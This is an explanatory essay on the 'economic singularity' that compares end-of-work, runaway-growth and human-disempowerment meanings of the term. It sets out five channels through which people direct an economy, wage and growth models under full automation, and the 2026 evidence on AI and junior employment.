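# The economic singularity: could automation produce an economy that humans no longer direct?

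## What is an economic singularity, and how does it differ from a technological one?

An economic singularity is a hypothetical point at which automation changes an economy so deeply that its familiar rules no longer apply. Writers disagree about which rules those are. Some mean the end of paid work for most people, others mean growth that keeps accelerating, and a smaller number mean an economy that people no longer direct, in which automated firms mostly produce for, trade with and invest in one another. The term is modelled on the older "technological singularity", the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and improves beyond people's ability to predict or control it.

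In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Ascended Economy?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The essay describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, people fill every role in and around the company, and most of them want something that has little to do with batteries. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice.

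The company then makes a series of changes, and the early ones each increase profits. It replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection), the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses. An investment fund run by another algorithm replaces the human shareholders. Finally the mother disappears too, and the company makes its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials from one site to another. Alexander asks the reader to imagine every company changing in this way, with automated banks lending to automated firms that supply other automated firms. Such an economy would open mines, lay railways and build robot factories, and it would show all the usual signs of growth. He calls it an "ascended economy", one that has drifted until it has no relation to human purposes.

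Each time automation replaces people in the company, it removes one means of human influence and makes the remaining ones more important, but no single replacement ends human direction. From inside the firm, each replacement looks like ordinary good management. Without the inventor and the workers, nobody on the factory floor can refuse an order, but the chief executive still chooses what to make. Once a program has the chief executive's job, the shareholders can still switch it off or give it another goal. If an automated fund holds the shares, the people whose money is in the fund can take it out. Customers can stop buying, and when the last human customer has gone, a legislature can still tax the company, break it up or ban its product.

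### Three meanings of one term

Calum Chace, a British writer of fiction and non-fiction about AI, used "economic singularity" to mean the end of paid work. In *Two Singularities*, a September blog post, Chace (2015) argued that the word "singularity" fitted the automation of jobs as well as the arrival of superintelligence, because he could not see what would follow it. He thought capitalism and liberal democracy had served people very well, but doubted that they would continue to do so once most people were unemployable, and could not say what should replace them. He also feared a world in which a small minority owned most of the wealth and only they were economically active. In *The Economic Singularity*, Chace (2016) introduced his book of that name with the claim that machines would come to do everything people do for money, and do it cheaper, faster and better.

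Chace (2025) says that he coined the term "economic singularity". He probably did coin it in his own sense, but the economist Robin Hanson had used it for something else seventeen years before Chace did. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) uses the term for a period in which consumption per person grows much faster than the rate at which people discount the future, which Hanson put at about 3 per cent a year. Such growth, if it lasted, would transform living standards within one generation. Hanson doubted that any single invention could cause it, because the invention would have to raise the return on the worst project that anyone in the world still finds worth funding. He thought all new technology combined might do it in roughly a century and a half.

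William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, took up the growth meaning in the same month as Chace's post, apparently independently. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he defined the hypothesis as the idea that computing and AI improve until they cross some boundary, after which economic growth accelerates sharply as improvements cascade through the economy. He built a model and a set of tests and concluded that the boundary was not near.

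Hanson meanwhile had widened the idea from one future event to a pattern in history. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of estimates of world output over two million years and found that three modes of steady growth described it well: hunting, farming and industry. He gave the figures to a wider readership in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. During the hunting era the human population, his stand-in for output, doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years. Industrial output came to double about every 15. Each switch took less time than a single doubling had taken under the old mode, and Hanson calls each switch a singularity. Another speed-up of the same size, between 60 and 250 times, would by his reckoning have the world economy doubling in somewhere between a week and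 a month. (Dividing 15 years by those two factors gives a tamer range, about three weeks to three months.)

Two switches are a small sample, and the evidence for the earlier one rests on rough guesses about prehistoric populations. The record may not contain separate growth modes at all. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* observes that the modern burst could equally be the latest part of one continuous acceleration. Hanson claims only that the pattern weakly suggests another switch.

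If a change of growth mode is an economic singularity, as he uses the term, the world has already been through at least one, the Industrial Revolution, and people still decided what the factories made. Whether an economy grows very fast is therefore a separate question from whether people still direct it.

The literature on economies that humans no longer direct is smaller and odder. Alexander described the ascended economy as "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land, whom he did not want to credit fully in case he had misread him. The idea had appeared earlier in fiction. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, examines Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*, in which an inventor sketches a planning system that runs on "interlocking unmanned companies". Decades later in the story, a set of resource-allocation algorithms called Economics 2.0 has made capitalism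 obsolete. People who want to take part must add so many extensions to their minds that a log of bids and requests replaces their stream of consciousness. Marszalski, a literary scholar, describes the novel's humanity as past the event horizon of the economic singularity, one of the few uses of the phrase for an economy that has left people behind. Writers on AI risk have since developed the same fear under other names, such as the "production web" and "gradual disempowerment".

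These three events could come in any combination. The Industrial Revolution brought fast growth without ending work. Work could also end without any measured growth. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2017), in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, imagines an economy in which automated processes supply everything at no cost. It has no wages, jobs or priced output, so its gross domestic product is zero, although everyone has what they need. Human direction of an economy could also end while plenty of people still had jobs, such as cutting one another's hair and minding one another's children, if those jobs made up a shrinking share of total output.

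### The technological singularity

The technological singularity is the older idea, and it concerns minds. It first appears on record in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" from 1983 and stressed that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. In a 1993 essay, he expected such minds between 2005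 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the widest audience by extrapolating trends in computing. In 2005 he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

These accounts do not fit together well. Kurzweil projects a smooth curve, while Good describes a sudden jump. Vinge denies that anyone can see past the event, which makes detailed forecasts of what follows hard to justify. Looser uses of the term have since multiplied. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, which he described as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description leaves out most of what Good and Vinge meant.

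None of these definitions covers who owns the machines, who buys what they make or who can order them to stop. Nordhaus does connect the two subjects in his summary of the computer scientists' view. He writes that once computers are superintelligent, humans become economically superfluous, meaning they make no difference to economic performance. But that is a prediction about how superintelligence would affect an economy, not part of the definition, and either event could happen without the other.

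People of ordinary ability run battery companies today, so a program of ordinary ability could run one too. Alexander's parable makes a "superintelligent" program the chief executive, but later in the same Slate Star Codex essay he requires only software that can make the sort of decisions a chief executive makes now. Hanson makes the same point about growth. In his view, machines that did most important mental tasks only as well as people would be enough, because manufacturers can build such a worker much faster than parents and schools can raise one. The cost of computing has also long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a workforce made of computers would fall at that faster rate. As spending on computers rose, more people and machines would work on improving them. Training would cost little, because the owner of one well-trained machine could copy it.

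A superintelligence could also exist for some time in an economy that had hardly changed. Most production depends not only on thinking but also on land, energy, specialised equipment, distribution and regulatory approval, and Hanson pointed out in 1998 that the input that improves most slowly will hold back the rest. A laboratory might have a machine that outthinks all its staff while people elsewhere still drive the trucks and dig the mines.

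In 2015 Chace expected jobs to end "well before" superintelligence arrived. By 2025 he expected a gap of a few years, with jobs still ending first, because machines could master everything people do for pay before they matched people at everything. He called 2040 a very reasonable possibility for the end of paid work. The heads of the large AI companies had suggested this decade, which he thought was too early because people are slow to adopt machines that already work.

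Alexander expected the opposite order. At the end of his essay, he wrote that superintelligence was probably too unstable and would explode "while still in the lab", before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He thought the ascended economy would result if AI reached human level, the economy grew fast and there was no early intelligence explosion.

Neither man offers a calculation, and their disagreement is about how fast AI systems will improve once they start to improve themselves. If that takes days, Alexander is right, and who directs the economy is a minor part of the question of who controls the superintelligence. If it takes years, who directs the economy is a separate question, because companies will automate one position after another as each system comes on sale, and owners, customers and governments will have those years in which to keep or lose control.

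### Why self-organisation is not the worry

Market economies have always run themselves, so the danger of an economic singularity is not simply that the economy would run itself. Economists use the term spontaneous order for a pattern that emerges when many people, acting separately, pursue their own ends and no coordinator arranges the result. Econlib's *The Power and Pervasiveness of Spontaneous Order* sums this up as "an unintended order of intentional action." Standard examples include language and the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case.

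Friedrich Hayek is the economist most closely associated with the idea. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) starts by observing that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among all the people in it. He wrote that the dispute over economic planning is about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many individuals should each plan for themselves, not about whether anyone should plan at all. A market works the second way, so no one plans the economy as a whole.

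Later work in complexity economics, which studies economies as systems of many interacting parts, made the absence of a central controller one of its starting assumptions. In 1989 researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico created an artificial stock market in which the traders were programs. When the programs seldom looked for new ways to forecast, the market settled where textbook theory predicts. When they searched more often, many kinds of trading strategies appeared and survived, and the market went through bubbles and crashes. The programs produced both order and disorder in the market without people losing control.

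Arthur, who worked in this tradition, noticed the same thing happening outside the laboratory. The first example in his 2011 McKinsey Quarterly essay, *The second economy*, is airport check-in. A passenger puts a card into a machine and gets a boarding pass three or four seconds later. In that time, computers look up the flight, the passenger's travel history, the security lists, the seat and lounge access, and may adjust the seating to balance the aircraft. At the port of Rotterdam, people with clipboards used to register freight and telephone ahead to its destination. By 2011, a portal read radio tags on the goods, and computers along the route dispatched them and rerouted them where necessary.

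Arthur called this growing mass of dealings between machines a second economy. He described it as autonomous, meaning that people design it but are not directly involved in running it, and as increasingly "self-organizing". By a rough calculation, he expected it to match the physical economy in size in about two decades, or around 2031. He said he had no interest in predicting the singularity. By 2017 he had gone further and argued that intelligence was moving from workers into networks of algorithms that need no central controller. One of his examples is a Chinese app that offers shoppers a loan within seconds, using one algorithm to recognise the customer's voice and others to look up bank accounts, credit history and social media.

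The second economy is automated and self-organising, but humans still direct it. The exchange at the airport begins because somebody wants to fly. If people gave up flying, it would stop, and if a government banned the use of travel history in security checks, engineers would have to remove that step.

In Hayek's account, the order of a market arises from the wants and local knowledge of individual people. Programs could take over the planning that these individuals do, and the economy would be just as self-organising but driven by different aims. Hayek also did not think that a market consists of spontaneous order alone. An editor's note from the Online Library of Liberty (OLL) explains that he classed the business firm with the orders that people construct on purpose, and Barry (1982) notes that he never regarded society as fully self-regulating, because he kept a role for government in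 enforcing the rules. Cato Unbound's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009) relays the objection that every spontaneous order contains constructed elements, so that the line between the two depends on one's point of view. Whether or not this succeeds as a criticism of Hayek, it is a useful description of markets, because the constructed parts, firms and laws, are places where people can deliberately intervene in an economy that nobody runs as a whole.

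### Five channels of direction

People influence what an economy produces in five ways, and the battery company has all of them.

Workers can refuse an order, go on strike, report a crime or do the job differently, and this matters for as long as production needs them.

They manage. Somebody decides that the factory will make car batteries this year and not batteries for drones.

Owners appoint managers and can tell them what to aim for. Alexander argued that humans should always be the stockholders "of last resort", because people funded the first companies, so the chain of shares ought to end with a person however many companies own one another. He added "is this right?" in brackets, and the doubt is fair, since shareholders have no influence if they cannot tell what the company is doing.

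People's spending influences companies without anyone having to organise it. When families buy fewer cars, the battery company sells fewer batteries, and its suppliers soon lose sales too. Alexander saw this as the main reason to expect an economy to stay tied to people, because the first companies had to sell to humans, and later ones to companies that did. He worried more about the length of the chain. If a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and a household, and each layer is slightly out of line with what the one below it wants, the hundredth could be badly out of line. In the human economy, for example, he was not sure what human need was served by a scheme to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic.

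The last channel is law, which covers taxes, bans, property rights and the rules of contract. The battery parable omits it, and Alexander discussed it only afterwards, with little hope. He imagined a ride-hailing service that exists only as code, takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it could not destroy the company without arresting every driver and passenger. Law is also slow, even where it can be enforced. Arthur reckons that Britain needed 30 to 50 years, and arguably a century or more, to adjust to the social damage of early industry through safety laws, protection for workers, proper housing and sanitation. Lawmakers had that long because the economy took years to double. If it doubled every month, they would not have enough time to respond, and this is the main way runaway growth could weaken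 human direction without formally taking any power away from people.

Given these five channels, "an economy that humans no longer direct" can mean one where a change in what people do through any of them no longer changes what the economy produces. Workers could strike without stopping any assembly line, and shareholders could elect a new board without changing the orders to suppliers. If households gave up cars for bicycles, battery output would stay the same, and if a parliament banned the batteries, factories would keep making them. If even one of the five channels still works, people can still direct the economy, though perhaps poorly.

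The test applies to people acting in large numbers, since a lone shopper makes no visible difference to battery output today and nobody concludes from this that spending is powerless. It measures only whether the economy responds to what people want. Alexander pictured an economy so productive that it fetches glacier water from Pluto for the same few billion customers. Even that economy passes if the deliveries stop when people no longer want the water. Human direction also comes in degrees. A channel's effects may become delayed or weak long before it stops working altogether, and an economy could spend decades in that condition.

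The test also doesn't measure fairness or whether the results are good. If ten people owned every machine on Earth and could redirect them at will, the economy would still be under human direction, but everyone else might be in the position that Chace feared. Conversely, Alexander imagined a philanthropist setting up an automated charity with a fixed preference for funding mathematics. Nobody could steer it afterwards, yet it might do only good. The case for caring about direction is that people make mistakes about what they want machines to do, and they can't correct them in an economy that no longer responds to them.

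The table sets the three meanings against the five channels.

| Meaning of "economic singularity" | What would count as its having happened | Channels it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The end of paid work for most people (Chace) | Most adults cannot sell their labour at a wage they could live on, because machines do the same tasks better and for less | Work, and most of management, which is also a paid job. Spending weakens too, unless people receive an income from somewhere else |
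| Runaway growth (Hanson, Nordhaus) | Growth accelerates sharply and keeps accelerating, until output doubles in months or weeks instead of decades | None directly. Law and human management may become too slow to matter |
| An economy humans no longer direct (Slate Star Codex) | Large changes in how people work, manage, own, spend and legislate leave production as it was | All five |

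## Would full automation end paid work?

Machines have taken over paid tasks for more than two centuries without putting most people out of work. Chace thinks this history is a poor guide to the future. He accepts the standard account, in which automation makes goods cheaper and people spend the savings on other things, which creates work for the people who make them. But most past automation replaced human or animal muscle and left people the work that needed thought. Software now does some of that work too. Chace lists driving, warehouse work, serving food, translating and writing simple marketing copy as jobs that machines already do alone in some places. Machines are getting better at paid tasks very quickly and people hardly at all, so he expects machines to eventually take over the remaining paid work unless people halt the improvement or it hits a limit he calls a "silicon ceiling".

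Economists usually answer predictions that automation will end paid work by pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. In fact, when a machine makes batteries cheaper, people buy more batteries or spend the savings on other things, such as holidays, and the total amount of work grows. Chace accepts this but replies that the new work need not go to humans. In the past it did, because each machine did one job and no machine yet existed for newly invented jobs. A machine that could learn any job could do the new ones as soon as they appeared.

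His example of a workforce that never recovered is the horse. By his count, 22 million horses worked in the United States in 1915, and the country has about two million horses today. Horses could pull carts as well as before, but engines drove the price of that work so low that it no longer paid for hay and a stable. The comparison shows that a whole class of workers can become too expensive to keep, though horses could not retrain for other work and had no savings or votes.

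Chace expects paid work to end suddenly rather than profession by profession. He argues that as long as people can do some jobs that machines can't, growing demand will provide work for almost everyone, although people will have to change jobs faster and faster. Once machines can do those jobs too, he expects nearly full employment to turn into nearly full unemployment in a short time, which he calls the avalanche. High employment in the 2030s would therefore not count against his tentative date of 2040 for the end of paid work.

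The avalanche depends on the last human-only jobs having room for everyone. If only therapists and judges remained, millions of former drivers and accountants could not all find work in those jobs at today's salaries. They would have to undercut one another to get hired, so pay might collapse even if employment held up.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists have a second reason to expect people to keep working, which applies even if machines are better at everything. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties gain from trade when each does more of the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose that a machine and a person can each write reports or cook meals. If the person gives up fewer reports to cook a meal than the machine does, both can gain when the person cooks more and the machine writes more.

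| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up to cook one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is a hundred times better at writing reports and ten times better at cooking. If the person spends an hour cooking instead of writing, they produce two more meals and one fewer report. The machine can then spend six minutes less on cooking and write ten more reports instead. Together they produce as many meals as before and nine more reports. At any price between half a report and five reports per meal, both sides of the trade benefit.

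So there is always something worth paying the person to do. But nobody will pay a cook more for two meals than the cost of the six minutes a machine would take to cook them. Every meal also needs ingredients, whether a person or a machine cooks it. The next table shows how the cook's pay changes as machines become cheap to copy, and then as their owners start to outbid farmers for land and energy.

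| | Machine time, per hour | Ingredients, per meal | Price of a meal | Cook's highest hourly wage | Meals that eight hours' pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few machines | $100 | $1 | $6 | $10 | 13 |
| Many machines | $10 | $1 | $1.50 | $1 | 5 |
| Many machines, and scarce land and energy | $10 | $4 | $4.50 | $1 | Fewer than 2 |

The figures are invented, but the mechanism is general. The first table holds for all three rows of the second, so the person keeps the same comparative advantage in cooking and always does better by trading. But in the last row, a full day's work buys fewer than two meals and leaves nothing for rent, so a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something in 1930, when cars and tractors were replacing them.

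### Wages in models of full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds the same ceiling on pay into a model of a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with computers. In his model, people and machines add to the same pile of finished work:

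X = L + Q / α

X is the amount of a task that gets done, L is the human labour used for it, and Q is the computing power used for it. α is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human work, and it is infinite for a task that machines cannot do. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. An economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, running logistics or doing science. It can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, which he suggests might include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists. He finds that machines eventually do some of every bottleneck task. The number of people is roughly fixed, so a bottleneck that only people worked on would stay the same size while everything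 else grew, and it would soon be worth using computing power there. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, though the theory might seem to imply that machines should specialise and leave some bottlenecks to people. In the theory, a large enough trading partner makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the machine does with meals and reports.

Once machines work on every bottleneck, a person earns the value of the computing power that their work saves. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise employers would replace them. Wages stay above zero but stop rising with the economy. The labour share, the part of national income that people receive for working, therefore shrinks towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

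The model gives no date for this, but Restrepo's figures allow a rough calculation. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the world's computers, on an estimate from 2023, at 10²¹. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain does, the world's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Capacity would have to double another 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains, and even then labour could receive up to half of all income in the model. Better algorithms could make this happen much sooner, since a machine doing someone's accounts need not use as much computing as a brain.

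Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce everything in the old way and earn the old wages. He admits that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources (the third row of the table), because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. He answers that AGI would also expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and returns to land would rise in any case. He writes that "we" own the land just as we own our labour. That is true of humanity as a whole, but tenants don't receive the returns to the land they rent.

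The path to this outcome could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is the main limit on automation, firms automate each task only when they can afford to, total wages rise throughout, and people have time to move to other work. If algorithms are the main limit, firms adopt each new one at once, and workers' pay drops immediately when machines learn the last task their group could do. The second path resembles Chace's avalanche, except that it affects one skill at a time and lowers pay instead of ending work.

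Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a more pessimistic result for the years before automation is complete. They rank tasks by the amount of computing each requires and let machines do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Some tasks always remain for people if the complexity of human work has no upper limit, but if it has one, as it might because the brain is finite, machines eventually reach it. In the main AGI scenario, as described in Korinek's overview of the work, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), machines reach the limit within 20 years, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Wages can fall even if automation is never complete, provided that machines advance quickly enough. After full automation, workers and computing are interchangeable, so the labour share would fall towards zero here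 too as computing grows.

Chace may be wrong about the order of events, because in this scenario wages would fall while people still had tasks that only they could do. The disagreement with Restrepo is about how fast machines learn compared with how fast people build data centres, and neither model can settle that.

Other papers predict that wages will fall to zero, sometimes on weak grounds. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, Stiefenhofer (2025) uses the standard Cobb-Douglas production function and concludes that wages approach zero as firms stop hiring people. But in his equation, each remaining worker adds more to output as the number of workers falls, so the wage would rise without limit. He later assumes, rather than derives, that wages decline exponentially as AGI labour spreads. His conclusion could still be true, but his mathematics does not support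 it.

Restrepo's result also concerns a very distant limit. The two hosts of a podcast on the economics of AI discussed his paper and wrote in their summary at Empiricrafting that they expect human-only work to keep the labour share above zero for centuries. One of them put the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 70 per cent before reading the paper and 71 per cent afterwards.

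### Work that customers want a person to do

Restrepo's ceiling on wages depends on every task having a finite α. A customer who wants something made by a person can't get it from a machine at any price, so for that customer α is infinite.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks such customers could support a large part of the job market. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), an essay on the MIT FutureTech website, he recalls that people once knew the weaver who made their shirts and the baker who made their bread, until factories separated products from their makers and buyers stopped caring who made them. Imas expects AI to make such goods so cheap that spending and jobs move to what he calls the "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the human involvement. According to a summary of the essay, he attributes this shift mainly to income effects, in which people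 spend a larger share of their money on what this sector sells as they get richer. That is a stronger claim than Baumol's cost disease, the older observation that haircuts and concerts take up more of people's budgets because they become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

His opening example is Starbucks. Machines that make coffee have existed for years, and the company spent several years automating its shops and running them with fewer staff. It then decided this was a mistake. Brian Niccol, its chief executive, credited better seating, ceramic cups and messages written by hand with persuading customers to stay. Starbucks now hires more baristas per shop and is removing some of the automation.

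This is one company's decision, and two of the three things Niccol mentioned are crockery and furniture. Still, the company tried using fewer people and then decided against it.

Restrepo rejects the objection that people will still want humans to do some jobs. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a machine as skilled as the world's best was available at any hour, or deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. In his view, enough computing power makes up for the missing person. This argument is stronger for medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get better, than for a handwritten note, which is valuable only because somebody bothered to write it. How many jobs survive depends partly on how much of what people buy is valued because a person did the work.

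How much paid work remained would also depend on who had money. Most Starbucks customers live mainly on wages. If most income went to the owners of computing power, baristas and musicians would have to earn their living from those owners. They could still sell their services to one another, but they would need money from outside the group to buy electricity and machine-made goods. Relational work could employ a great many people if ownership were widespread or a government shared out the income, but a few people who owned all the machines would need only a limited number of baristas.

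### The evidence in 2026

Payroll records show no general loss of jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the group most exposed to AI.

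Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were largest in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, and absent where they mainly used it to help with tasks.

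Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say that these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some differences between exposed and unexposed jobs predate ChatGPT. The most important caveat is education. Young workers in the most exposed jobs fell about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed, but the gap shrank to 9 points and became only weakly significant when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. They point out that education could be a rival explanation, or it could be how AI harms these workers, if AI is best at what people learn from books.

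Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, so a study that measures only one factor may pick up the effect of the other. Each factor alone predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly vanished. They do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, because they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

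Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, which supports those who blame remote work. Remote work could also plausibly reduce junior hiring by depriving young staff of feedback. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, studied a large American company where staff received more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and young staff gained most. The company hired fewer beginners while its offices were closed and resumed hiring them when the offices reopened, except for teams whose members worked in different places. Using national data, the three economists estimate that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24.

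Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler's paper used "very indirect" measures of remote work and even weaker measures of AI use. Employers tell him that AI is mostly an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. EPI's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

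The two camps have partly tested each other's claims. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, their 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. The results can differ because one team counts young people in work and the other counts the junior share of new hires. Remote work probably better explains how the decline began, but it explains less well why the payroll gap has kept widening since July 2025, unless remote work was still spreading or its effects arrive late. The New York Fed (2026) put unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.6 per cent in March 2026, up from 3.6 per cent in March 2019. The 64 per cent estimate does not cover the latest part of that rise.

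NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most heavily in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12 per cent in the two years after they adopted it. This does not show that AI created the jobs, since growing firms have more money for both software and recruits, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI simply replaces workers.

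None of this tests Chace's avalanche directly, since he expects nearly everyone to have a job until shortly before the end. But he also predicts that people will change jobs more and more often, which can already be checked, and so far American workers are changing jobs less often. In the payroll records, the rates at which firms hire and workers leave have both fallen since 2022, at every age and every level of exposure to AI.

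### Bargaining power

A strike works because the stoppage costs the employer more than the workers are asking for. If machines could replace the strikers, the employer would lose at most the price of the computing needed to replace them. That price limits wages, so it also limits what workers can win by refusing to work. Restrepo writes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed," whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

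He writes this about a world in which many people may still have jobs. People could therefore lose the ability to direct the economy through their work well before paid work ended, and employment figures would not show the loss. A few workers could also keep that ability for a while after most paid work had ended. If machines could do everything except one bottleneck task, the few people who did it could stop the whole economy by refusing to work, and they would have more power than any union has now.

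Losing the power to strike would not by itself take away people's other means of influence. Citizens can vote in elections, and shareholders at company meetings, without having a job. Their spending would also give them influence, but the income for it would have to come from property or the state. Retired people already live this way. A retired bus driver can no longer stop the buses by striking, but she can vote for a council that runs more of them, move her pension savings out of the bus company or take the train.

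## Would full automation make growth accelerate without limit?

In the standard account, a shortage of people limits economic growth. A battery company can use its profits to build a second factory, but it can't build the workers to run it, so each new factory adds less than the last. Rich countries have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution by making each worker about 2 per cent more productive every year. If machines could do everything workers do, a company could build its workforce as well as its factories, and growth might speed up a great deal. How much depends on how well the machines can substitute for people.

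Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software) and L is labour. The weight of capital in production is a, which lies between 0 and 1. The value of r, which can't exceed 1, determines how easily firms can replace labour with capital, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 5 per cent more machines per worker when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 20 per cent more when it is 2.

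Take an economy in which a is 0.4 and one unit of capital and one of labour produce one unit of output. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.4/K + 0.6/L)

The labour term stays at 0.6 however much capital this economy adds, so even infinite capital would raise output only to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, a gain of two thirds.

If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5 and the formula becomes:

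Y = (0.4√K + 0.6√L)²

As the capital stock, K, grows, the labour term hardly matters and output approaches 0.16 times K. Doubling capital then almost doubles output, even if the population never changes.

| Capital, with labour fixed at 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.25 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
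| 100 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 11 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 40 | 297 | 1,648 |

The four columns are hard to tell apart when capital has only doubled, so we can learn little from ordinary economic data about what a hundredfold increase would do. The elasticity can also change when someone invents a new kind of machine. In their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity between capital and labour at one or less. They see the central question as whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

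### Machines that build machines

If a machine could do anything a person can, output would depend almost entirely on the number of machines:

Y = AK

A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that one machine can build in that time. If people invest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the same rate:

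growth = sA − d

Suppose $100 of capital produces $40 of goods a year, people invest a quarter of those goods, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5 per cent a year. If better designs double A, the output per dollar of capital, growth triples to 15 per cent, because the machines produce twice as much but wear out no faster.

Fast growth of this kind accelerates only if A keeps rising. If A improved by 2 per cent a year in the same example, growth would reach 15 per cent after 35 years and 35 per cent after 70. People might save less as they grew richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about savers this could not stop the acceleration. It would stop only if people became less patient fast enough as their wealth grew.

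Fast growth would not require full automation. If machines could build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still took people, the stock of machines could grow at 15 per cent a year while consumption grew much more slowly. In a version of the model where the elasticity for consumer goods is exactly one and capital has a weight of one third, consumption would grow at 5 per cent a year.

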